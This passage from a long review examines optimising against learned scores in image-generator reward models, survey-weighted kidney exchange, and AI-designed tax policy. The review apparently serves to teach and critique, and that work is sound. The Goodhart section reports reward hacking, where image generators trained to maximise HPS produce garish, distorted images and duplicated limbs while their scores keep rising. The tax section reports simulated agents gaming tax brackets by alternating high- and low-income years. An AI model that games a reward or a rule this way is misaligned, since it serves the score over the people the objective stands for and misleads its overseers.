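One defence of such tuning is that most users want attractive pictures, so a generator should produce them by default. Guo and colleagues accept a default but argue that an explicit request should override it. They point out that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can make both conventional and deliberately ugly images well, which suggests that users need not choose between the two. Their argument is weaker for a city district, where thousands of people have to share one result.

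### Bodies and faces

Optimising for a score can also change parts of an image that the prompt doesn't specify. Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to raise the scores of images from three generators, with prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". They used a classifier to check each image for sexualised content before and after optimisation. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points when the subject was female and 7 points when the subject was male. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for female subjects as for male subjects.

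A second experiment started from images of people of different apparent races and used prompts that did not specify race, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". Of the people who had not looked White, 89% did after optimisation for HPS, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. People who had looked White nearly always still did. A program classified apparent race by comparing CLIP's encoding of each image with its encodings of photographs of people who had reported their own race. HPS is a modified version of CLIP, which might have inflated the HPS figure, but ImageReward is built on BLIP and its shift was nearly as large.

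Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one such bias to the people who supply the ratings. They asked 47 participants to rank 20 sets of four faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. The researchers compared only those two, so that flaws in generated images could not affect the result. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality, and the tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

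This matters for leaderboards, which rank generators by users' choices between pairs of images. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a contest scored with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They entered the more attractive generated faces against the less attractive real ones, and the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about two comparisons in three. When more attractive real faces competed against less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The simulation suggests that a developer could climb a leaderboard by making faces prettier, though it doesn't show that anyone has done so.

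The reward models have the same bias. Mannering and colleagues altered 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 images. For four of five preference models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, for which the correlation was 0.30. Its annotators were told to consider accuracy, fidelity and harmlessness, which may have left less room for personal taste.

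The researchers then gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the HPS score. A separate model estimated that average attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps. The HPS score rose while the images moved away from the prompt.

Mannering and colleagues also tried a correction that adjusts each score for the attractiveness of the face. For images from one generator, it cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. A developer can make such a correction only for a bias that someone has already identified and measured.

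### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With aesthetic scores, this problem is different from bias in the pool of raters, though the two are easy to confuse. The LAION predictor already gave Picasso low scores before anyone optimised images for its score. An auditor can find such a bias by scoring a fixed set of pictures, and ratings from other people might remove it. But even with perfectly representative raters, optimisation can create a gap between the score and what people like, and the gap widens as the search continues.

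Suppose the true appeal of images follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model that scores them adds an independent random error with the same distribution. On average, half of an image's score is real appeal and half is error. The highest-scoring of 10 images has an expected score of about 2.2 and a true appeal of about 1.1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has an expected score of about 4.6 and a true appeal of about 2.3. The larger search doubles the gap between score and true appeal because it selects for errors that raise the score as well as for appeal.

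True appeal still rises in this example. For it to fall, the errors have to grow faster than the appeal, which can happen when the search reaches images unlike any that people rated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this in language models, with a second reward model standing in for people's true judgement. As optimisation continued, the score from the model being optimised against kept rising while the second model's score eventually fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection.

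Image generators follow the same pattern. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained a generator called Janus-Pro to maximise HPS. Its HPS and LAION scores rose, but its images became garish and matched their prompts less well, and the measurements began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The researchers found distorted objects and duplicated limbs whichever reward they used.

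The reward models failed to penalise extra limbs. Presumably hardly any raters wanted them, so a more diverse pool of raters would not solve this problem. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one visibly defective image and one without visible defects. HPS gave the sound image the higher score in 53% of pairs, and the LAION predictor did in 42%.

The training method can make matters worse. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a run in which image quality collapsed at around step 160 while the HPS score kept rising. The method used in that run divides each score's difference from its group's average by the spread of scores in the group. Two images with scores of 0.300 and 0.302 therefore change the generator as much as two with 0.2 and 0.4, although the smaller difference may be noise. *Pref-GRPO* instead compares the images in pairs and rewards each for the share of comparisons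 it wins, which delays or prevents the collapse.

Moderate optimisation can still improve a generator. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the target score and PickScore, a separate check, rose together at first. Later PickScore stalled or fell, people appeared in scenes whose prompts had not mentioned them, and the style drifted towards anime. Stopping early avoids the worst of this, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that it leaves the underlying causes in place. Early stopping also requires an independent way to tell when to stop. PickScore is imperfect for this because it has its own biases, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fresh human judgements among other checks.

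Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to develop a second reward, which they added to penalise visible defects. On a separate benchmark, the generator's realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, so the developer again has to choose how to weight two criteria.

Rater bias and over-optimisation also compound each other. In real photographs, attractiveness has a correlation of only 0.35 with HPSv3, which might be tolerable in a score used to sort a photo album. But in the experiment with the unattractive face, 20 steps of optimisation against an earlier version of HPS were enough to produce the opposite of what was requested. Optimisation pushed the image much further towards the raters' bias than any rater had asked for.

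### Is there something shared to learn?

Learned scores may reflect more than their raters' prejudices. In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) argues that beauty has an objective basis, which people perceive through their own experience and neural networks can partly recover. To support this, Rusnak compared how different networks organise the same images, listing for each image the others that a network encodes most similarly. Different networks' lists overlapped more for photographs that people had rated as beautiful than for those they had rated as unattractive.

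Rusnak found the same pattern with ChineseCLIP, whose training data come almost entirely from China, and with a network that learned from images without captions. The pattern also appeared after Rusnak added a collection of mainly Asian art rated by Chinese people and allowed only one image per type of subject in each group. These results are evidence against the objection that the networks share a Western idea of beauty because they learned from Western pictures.

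These checks make a purely Western explanation less plausible. But beautiful photographs may also have sharper focus and a clearer subject, and those features could make networks agree about an image even if they have nothing to do with beauty. Agreement about which images are similar also doesn't show which is better. Even if Rusnak is right, a reward model could learn both the shared structure and a preference for pretty faces, and a search would exploit both.

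*Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* (Krol and McCormack, 2026) compares learned aesthetic judgements with one artist's taste. The artist had written a program that makes abstract line drawings from 17 adjustable parameters, and had exhibited and sold embroideries based on the drawings. The artist ranked 100 of the drawings by making 1,500 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then ranked the same drawings using two methods. The pointwise method, CLIP-IQA, scores each drawing by whether CLIP places it closer to the words "good design" or "bad design". The pairwise method has a vision-language model choose the more artistic of two drawings at a time, and combines the choices into a ranking.

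Overall, both methods' rankings were close to the artist's, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.80, compared with 0.06 to 0.43 for four older measures based on complexity. But the 100 drawings included many messy, randomly generated ones, and much of the agreement may come from ranking those near the bottom. Each method's top twenty included nine of the artist's top twenty, and its top five included none of the artist's top five.

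The artist also used both methods to evolve new drawings. CLIP-IQA ranked 100 designs in less than a second, while the full set of pairwise comparisons took about 16 minutes, but the artist preferred the pairwise method because it responded better to written instructions. When prompted for butterflies, it found several designs that resembled them. After several generations, though, it often drifted towards drawings that were too dark and dense, and telling the model to avoid them did not fully solve the problem.

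## Kidney exchange with moral weights taken from the public

The statistical model that turns people's choices between images into scores can also turn their choices between patients into scores. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public which of two patients should receive a kidney, converted the answers into weights, and put the weights into an algorithm that plans transplants. They then simulated how the weights affected who received a kidney.

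### Choosing a plan of swaps

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade. In the simplest trade, two donors each give to the other's patient. In longer cycles, each donor gives to the next pair's patient. All the operations in a cycle must happen at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. Exchanges therefore usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. A donor with no patient of their own can also start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next pair's patient.

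A plan is a set of cycles and chains in which no pair appears twice. The standard objective function adds up the weights of the transplants in the plan, so if every transplant has a weight of 1, the best plan is the one with the most transplants. Exchanges find the best plan by integer programming, in which each possible cycle or chain gets a variable that is 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not.

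Suppose four pairs have the following blood types. Patients with type O can receive only from type O donors, and patients with type AB can receive from anyone.

| Pair | Patient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | AB |

Pair 1 can swap with pair 4 or form a three-way cycle with pairs 2 and 3, but not both, because its donor can give only one kidney. The algorithm picks the three-way cycle, so the patient in pair 4 keeps waiting.

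Several plans are often equally large. If one pair has a patient with type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs have the reverse, only one of those two can swap with the first. Which one does depends on details of the software. Freedman and colleagues used their moral weights only to settle ties like this.

### From survey answers to weights

The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example; 80 people said a policy should consider it and 10 said it should not. Health behaviour such as diet and drug use came next (53 to 5), followed by general health unrelated to kidney disease (44 to 9). Far fewer people wanted a policy to consider dependents (18) or criminal record (9), so the researchers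 kept only the top three attributes.

They gave each attribute two values, which makes eight possible patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. In a new group of 289 people, each person chose which patient in every pair should get the only available kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices.

Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, using a profile's score, p, in place of e^r in the formula for images. The probability that someone chooses A over B is then p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). They illustrate the fitting with three patients and 100 people judging each pair. Suppose 63 people choose A over B, 72 choose A over C, and 58 choose B over C. If A's score is set at 1, the best-fitting scores for B and C are 0.57 and 0.40. The model then predicts that A beats B with probability 1 / 1.57, or 64%, that A beats C 71% of the time, and that B beats C 59% of the time.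 The fit is close but not exact because only two scores can be adjusted to match three results.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
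| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The top score is more than four times the next one, so about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues warn that this ratio does not make saving the first patient four times as important. The scores measure how widely people agree, not how strongly they feel, so the gap between two scores would be enormous even if everyone preferred one patient only slightly.

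### What the tie-break does

The algorithm runs twice. The first run gives every transplant a weight of 1 and finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second run uses the profile scores as weights but requires the plan to include at least that many transplants, so the scores can affect who receives a transplant but can't reduce the total. Freedman and colleagues sensibly added this restriction because they had never asked anyone to choose between, for example, two patients with one profile and three with another.

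They compared this algorithm with the standard one in 20 simulations of five years each. Pairs joined and left the pool daily, and half of the planned transplants fell through, to reflect late medical and logistical problems. Both algorithms matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, but the weighted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile.

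Almost all of this difference was among hard-to-match pairs, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms. Hard-to-match pairs have too few suitable kidneys available, so they compete in ties most often.

When the researchers replaced the original scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results barely changed. The size of the weights can matter in principle. With the original scores, a plan that saves one patient from the top of the table and one from the bottom beats a plan that saves two from the second row, by 1.003 to 0.472. With the evenly spaced weights, the second plan wins by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases were evidently too rare in the simulations to make much difference. This is reassuring, because the size of a Bradley–Terry score is weak evidence of moral importance.

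### Giving the same answer twice

Freedman and colleagues surveyed each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues gave the same people the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the details appeared. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when one patient had a clear advantage, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time in three controversial cases. Only five of the 52 answered every repeated case the same way each time.

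People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the departures. They were least consistent when the two patients scored similarly under their own Bradley–Terry weights. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn a person's weights, because close calls are also the most informative questions.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to limited data, but models fitted to answers generated by a perfectly consistent rule agreed 89% of the time, so people seem to change how they decide from one day to the next.

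*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 people, found that participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time on average. Some came to rely more on the attribute they cared about most. This could reflect fatigue, which an algorithm should ignore, or a considered view that is still forming, which it should follow. The paper concludes that researchers cannot tell the two apart from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

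Instability is a bigger problem for a tool that imitates one doctor than for a ranking based on hundreds of people, because random wavering largely averages out across a group, except when opinion is evenly divided. In one of Boerstler's cases, the first patient stood to gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, while the second stood to gain 20 years but was obese and had spent less time on the waiting list. The first patient won 52.9% of the choices, a narrow margin when people depart from their usual answer about 14% of the time. If people's views shift in the same direction as they think longer, a larger sample will only measure their first impressions more precisely.

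### How people reason about the cases

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney and why. When shown several possible strategies, many favoured weighting attributes, but they could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much. Their explanations also fit a weighted sum poorly. One person treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, because they thought one child losing a parent was already enormous suffering. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, when they thought the risk of dying on dialysis became serious. Some counted only young children. Another gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise similar.

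Several of these habits violate the condition for adding separate scores, which is that the trade-off between some criteria must not depend on the levels of the others. Freedman and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each profile as a whole. That is practical with eight profiles, but ten yes-or-no attributes would produce 1,024 profiles.

While explaining their views, four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant. One had dismissed a patient's ability to work after the transplant, then decided it indicated quality of life. A survey that recorded only choices would not have captured the reason for the change.

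A weighted sum may still predict people's choices fairly well even if they don't reason that way. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) fitted one for each of 26 people from academic communities. These sums correctly predicted 76% of the participants' answers to new questions, and 82% for the 13 who had also explained their choices in writing. Language models given those explanations reached at most 79%.

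### Asking about results instead of patients

Zilberstein and colleagues object to questions about patients for a different reason, that such questions confuse means with ends. Each of their participants instead answered about 40 questions comparing the results of whole allocation systems for donor hearts. In one question, the second system would prevent 692 deaths a year on the waiting list and add 0.7 years of life per donor heart, but perform 55 fewer transplants a year for people from disadvantaged communities. The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the overall transplant rate, 0.10 and 0.09 for transplant rates in two disadvantaged groups, and 0.04 for the distance a heart travels.

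The researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise this weighted sum and tested it on US records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain achieved 92%, so the other five weights added little to the total. They did affect who benefited, as the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities was 66% under the trained policy and 61% under the simple rule.

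This approach lets people weigh consequences they would never see when choosing between two patients. But it leaves out objections to how a system gets its results. Someone who thinks no patient should lose a place because of past drinking can't express that by choosing between two sets of totals.

### Opinion and rightness

Even a careful survey measures what people think is right, and people can be wrong. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements often reflect racial and other biases that people themselves reject. To guard against this, they left out attributes that most people consider irrelevant, but they admit that subtler biases could remain.

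The weight on alcohol in the profile scores combines two reasons for giving a patient lower priority. Some interviewees in the 2025 study saw past drinking as a sign that a patient might not look after a new kidney, while others saw it as misconduct that weakened the patient's claim. Doctors can check the prediction against medical evidence, but that evidence can't settle the question of blame. Since drinking after diagnosis disqualifies a patient from the waiting list, the scores lower patients' priority for drinking before diagnosis.

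The objection also applies to real policy. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which designs US allocation rules, has been developing a points system for kidneys from deceased donors. Its committees used online exercises to ask the public to rank the attributes that such a system might use (OPTN, 2022). The economist Alvin Roth, who helped design kidney exchange, had worried about this approach in a blog post, *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), because it would take priorities from "focus groups of interested parties" through a procedure for aggregating opinions.

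The usual reply is that an exchange has to use somebody's weights. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees already set them, often in an opaque and ad hoc way, and consider factors such as which hospital registered the pair. A published survey is at least open to criticism. The researchers do not recommend using their own weights. They say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, and should give whoever sets the weights expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

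Asking a language model for the weights would only replace the public's opinion with a less accountable one. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the same eight profiles to models released in 2024 and 2025. All the models' rankings matched the public's for the top two and bottom two profiles, but many models gave more weight to drinking than to age, while the public did the opposite. In a related test that allowed respondents to flip a coin, people chose the coin flip far more often than any of the models did.

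The coin flip also weakens the reply that an exchange has to use somebody's weights. An exchange could break ties by lottery, which would give tied patients equal chances without ranking them by age or habits. That is also a moral choice, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how much a history of drinking should count. Defenders of the survey weights would have to show that the public's ranking is better than equal chances, and they can't show that with the survey.

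Using the weights only to break ties limits the harm in one respect, since it never reduces the number of transplants to favour a preferred patient. But it does much less to protect the patients who lose the ties. In the simulations, tie-breaking alone gave the most favoured patients nearly twice the chance of a transplant that the least favoured had. It could determine whether a 70-year-old former drinker with type O blood receives a kidney.

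## Tax and redistribution policies designed to maximise social welfare

Freedman's team used its survey weights only to break ties between transplant plans. Tax policy rarely allows weights to be limited in this way, because almost any change in the rates makes some people richer and others poorer. To compare tax policies, economists use a social welfare function, an objective function that combines the welfare of everyone in a society into a single number, with each person as a criterion.

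### One table, three rankings

Suppose a society of three people is choosing between three tax policies. Heavier taxes discourage work, so total income falls as incomes become more equal.

| Policy | Incomes after tax | Total income | Lowest income | Equality | Equality × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 30, 110 | 150 | 10 | 0.33 | 50 |
| Moderate tax | 20, 50, 70 | 140 | 20 | 0.64 | 90 |
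| Heavy tax | 25, 30, 35 | 90 | 25 | 0.89 | 80 |

A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare. If welfare equals income, this function ranks no tax first, the moderate tax second and the heavy tax last. A worst-off-first function is a priority order that compares the lowest incomes first and the next lowest only to break ties. It reverses the utilitarian ranking. The third function multiplies equality by total income and ranks the moderate tax first and no tax last.

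Equality here is calculated from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For N people, the index is the sum of the income gaps between all pairs, counting each pair once, divided by N times the total income. Equality is then 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini, which is 1 if everyone has the same income and 0 if one person has everything. With no tax, the gaps are 20, 80 and 100, so the Gini index is 200/450 and equality is one third. Planners can also seek equality between regions, as some do when siting wind turbines.

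Multiplying equality by total income gives no weight to the richest person's income, although the product looks like an even-handed compromise. For three people, it always equals twice the lowest income plus the middle one, so the moderate tax scores 2 × 20 + 50 = 90. In a group of any size, the weights fall in equal steps from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. If the richest person's income doubles and nobody else's changes, the score stays the same, so adopting this function means valuing the top income only for the tax it yields.

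The utilitarian ranking also depends on how income affects welfare. If an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many, welfare might be closer to the square root of income. The moderate tax then ranks first, with a welfare score of 19.9, compared with 19.1 for no tax and 16.4 for the heavy tax.

### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a program to set income tax rates in a simulated economy. Four or ten AI agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. Each house uses one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. An agent's utility rises with its coins, though less with each extra coin, and falls with the labour it performs.

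Each run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year a planner, which is also a neural network, sets a rate between 0 and 100% for each of seven income brackets. The simulation collects the tax at the end of the year and shares it equally among the agents. The planner receives data on incomes and trades but not on skills, so it cannot tax ability directly.

Learning takes place at two levels. The agents learn by trial and error how to raise their own utility under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes raise social welfare given how the agents respond. Training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. Agents that have not yet learned to earn much may also stop working, because the disutility of labour and the taxes leave them worse off than doing nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the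 agents without taxes at first and introduced the disutility of labour gradually. They then exposed the agents to random tax rates before the planner began optimising. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve.

The researchers ran the system with two objectives. One was equality times productivity, where productivity is total income. They called the other utilitarian, but it is a weighted average of the agents' welfare, with each agent's weight proportional to one divided by its income. An agent with 10 coins therefore counts eleven times as much as one with 110. If welfare equals income, this function scores the three policies in the table 21, 36 and 29, so the no-tax policy ranks last instead of first.

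Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three baselines: no tax, a simplified version of the 2018 US federal schedule, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a preprint of *The AI Economist*, give the formula for the tax rate on the next coin earned at income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z))

G(z) is the average weight that the planner gives to people earning more than z, and the rate is higher when this weight is lower. a(z) is large when many people earn about z and few earn more. A high rate at z then discourages many people but collects little from those above z. The elasticity, e(z), is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of any extra income.

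Elasticity is the hardest of the three to measure. A standard statistical estimate from the simulation gave about 0.87, but the formula produced the highest social welfare when the researchers set elasticity to about 3. If G is 0.4 and a is 1.5, raising elasticity from 0.87 to 3 cuts the tax rate from 31% to 12%. Much of the discrepancy between the two elasticities comes from trade. Saez's analysis assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled agents lost income even though neither earned enough to pay that rate. Zheng and colleagues gave the Saez baseline the elasticity that worked best for it, which made the comparison fairly demanding.

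In a simpler economy that satisfies Saez's assumptions, the planner's tax rates nearly matched those from his formula. In the main four-agent economy, the planner beat the Saez tax by more than 8% on the weighted utilitarian objective and more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The Saez tax always beat the US schedule on the utilitarian objective but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

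In the four-agent economy, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and low rates above and below that range. The most skilled agent transferred 46% more to the others than under the baselines. The schedules changed with the map's layout and with which agents started near the wood, and Zheng and colleagues had no intuitive explanation for them, so a government would find it hard to defend such a tax to the people paying it.

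### How the agents gamed the tax

High-earning agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which put more of their earnings into brackets with low rates. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins each year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 60. If the two rates were swapped, the steady earner would pay 20 and the irregular earner 60. Consistent with this, the researchers saw no such gaming in the simulation under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income.

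When agents gamed the tax rates, the AI planner lost some revenue but still collected more than the baselines. It had learned its rates while agents were already gaming them, which gave it an advantage over a planner who assumes that people will behave as they did before the tax changed. However, the agents could not hide income, so the planner had no incentive to guard against evasion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the system's ranking of tax policies depends on the welfare function and on which responses the simulation leaves out.

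Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in the first version of *The AI Economist*, also tested one of the learned schedules on people. Groups of four online workers played for real money in a simplified game without trading. In 51 usable games, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity. In another 60 games, it beat all three baselines on welfare weighted by inverse income. The players often blocked each other's access to wood and stone, which the AI agents had not learned to do. The researchers had to divide the income thresholds by three because people earned less than the agents. Zheng and colleagues did not recommend any of their schedules for real use.

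### Letting players vote on the rule

The AI Economist's designers chose its welfare functions themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained a system to find a way of sharing money that people would vote for. The team, based mainly at DeepMind, used a four-player game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, up to 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule called a mechanism determines how much each player gets back.

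The researchers compared the system's rule with three others. Strict egalitarianism gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin a player contributes. Liberal egalitarianism pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the other three players each contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

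| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a practical weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin contributed, so contributions fall during the game. The libertarian rule encourages contributions but preserves the initial inequality. Under liberal egalitarianism, the richer player in the example gets back half of what they contribute, and real players in that position tended to limit their contributions.

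Koster and colleagues trained neural networks on earlier games to imitate human players. They predicted each simulated player's vote from the player's payouts under two rival rules, divided by the number of coins the player started with. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most predicted votes. Because predicted votes are a proxy for real ones, the researchers tested the result on new players and used the data from those games to improve the simulation. The proxy also contains a welfare judgement, because a coin has five times as much influence on the predicted vote of a player who started with 2 coins as on the predicted vote of a player who started with 10. This weighting resembles the AI Economist's inverse-income weights, except that the researchers based it on how people had voted.

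The winning rule is close to liberal egalitarianism, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. Players may like this because it punishes free riders. *Deep mechanism design* notes that people in such games will even pay to punish them.

The three main experiments involved 4,776 people. In the voting experiments, people played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted on which to use for a further paid block. The system's rule won 66.2% of 776 votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% of 740 against the libertarian rule, and 54.5% of 1,744 against liberal egalitarianism. When the players' starting coins were most unequal, it won 47.4% of votes against liberal egalitarianism, too close to show which rule players preferred. In a further experiment, 61 people trained for about an hour to share out the money themselves, earning £2 per vote.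 New players preferred the system's rule to the trainees' decisions by 62.4% to 37.6%.

Winning votes is a questionable objective when a majority can gain at a minority's expense. Koster and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained a second system on simulated players who only maximised their own returns. Its rule neglected the richer player and paid mostly the other three. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost. Real players preferred the original rule by 57.2% to 42.8%. The others needed the richer player's contributions, which gave that player some protection that a minority with nothing to withhold would lack. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, but someone would then have to choose those protections without relying on the vote.

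*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects that Democratic AI is essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. That seems an accurate description of the experiment, in which players judged two rules after a few minutes' experience of each and could not discuss them or propose a third. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to develop policies, and say that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt them.

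### Language models as citizens

More recent projects use language models as the simulated citizens, because a model can play a person with a given occupation and opinions. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 copies of a small Llama model different biographies and skill levels based on US census data. Each copy chose how many hours to work. Another copy acted as planner, reading the results of past tax years and proposing changes to the tax rates.

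The planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93% over the actual US rates. But a grid search around that schedule found one that raised it by 114%, and a tuned Saez schedule also beat the planner's in a second test with simpler workers. The size of these gains is hard to interpret because, in the first test, the models acting as workers reported whether they were satisfied with their taxes, and the simulation cut their utility by about half if they were not. A schedule could score much better by changing those reports, even if incomes hardly changed.

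By contrast, *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner outperformed the Saez formula in the paper's own simulation. The results of such comparisons depend heavily on how well the formula is tuned, as the gap between elasticities of 0.87 and 3 shows.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted for each other and kept the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a planner introduced a good tax schedule and drifted when the schedule was poor. The smaller election illustrates how majority rule can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about how people would vote.

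*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject it, only one of twelve models made offers that matched the human average of 40%. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better by cooperating, people cooperate in about 20% to 50% of rounds. Every model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. Ten of eleven models also failed to reproduce the decline over time in people's contributions to a common fund. A simple rule, under which players contribute if others do, reproduced this decline well, with contributions falling from 48% of players' coins to 7%.

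That decline makes equal sharing fail in Koster's game. A planner that tested equal sharing on language models could easily conclude that it works. Koster's simulated players were much smaller networks, but they had learned from thousands of people playing the same game.

### Arrow's theorem

These systems all assume that it makes sense to rank whole societies from better to worse. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that limits how anyone can build such a ranking from the rankings of individuals. In its usual modern form, it asks for a rule that meets four conditions:

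- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the social ranking puts X above Y.
- The social ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of other options.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule can meet all four and always produce a complete and transitive ranking.

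A majority's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people can divide 90 coins as (50, 40, 0), (0, 50, 40) or (40, 0, 50), and each wants as many coins as possible. Two of the three prefer the second division to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third, so every division loses to another. Democratic AI could have had the same problem, but when Koster and colleagues ran a simulated tournament among a wide range of simpler rules, no other rule beat liberal egalitarianism.

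A defender of social welfare functions can drop the assumption that we know only how each person ranks the options. The theorem does not rule out adding up people's welfare if everyone's welfare is on a common scale. A utilitarian needs to compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses, and a worst-off-first planner needs to know who is worst off. In the AI Economist, the designers supplied the scale by giving every agent the same utility formula. A real government has no such formula. It can use income as a proxy, but then it has to justify treating an extra 100 coins as equally good for two people with the same income when one of them is seriously ill.

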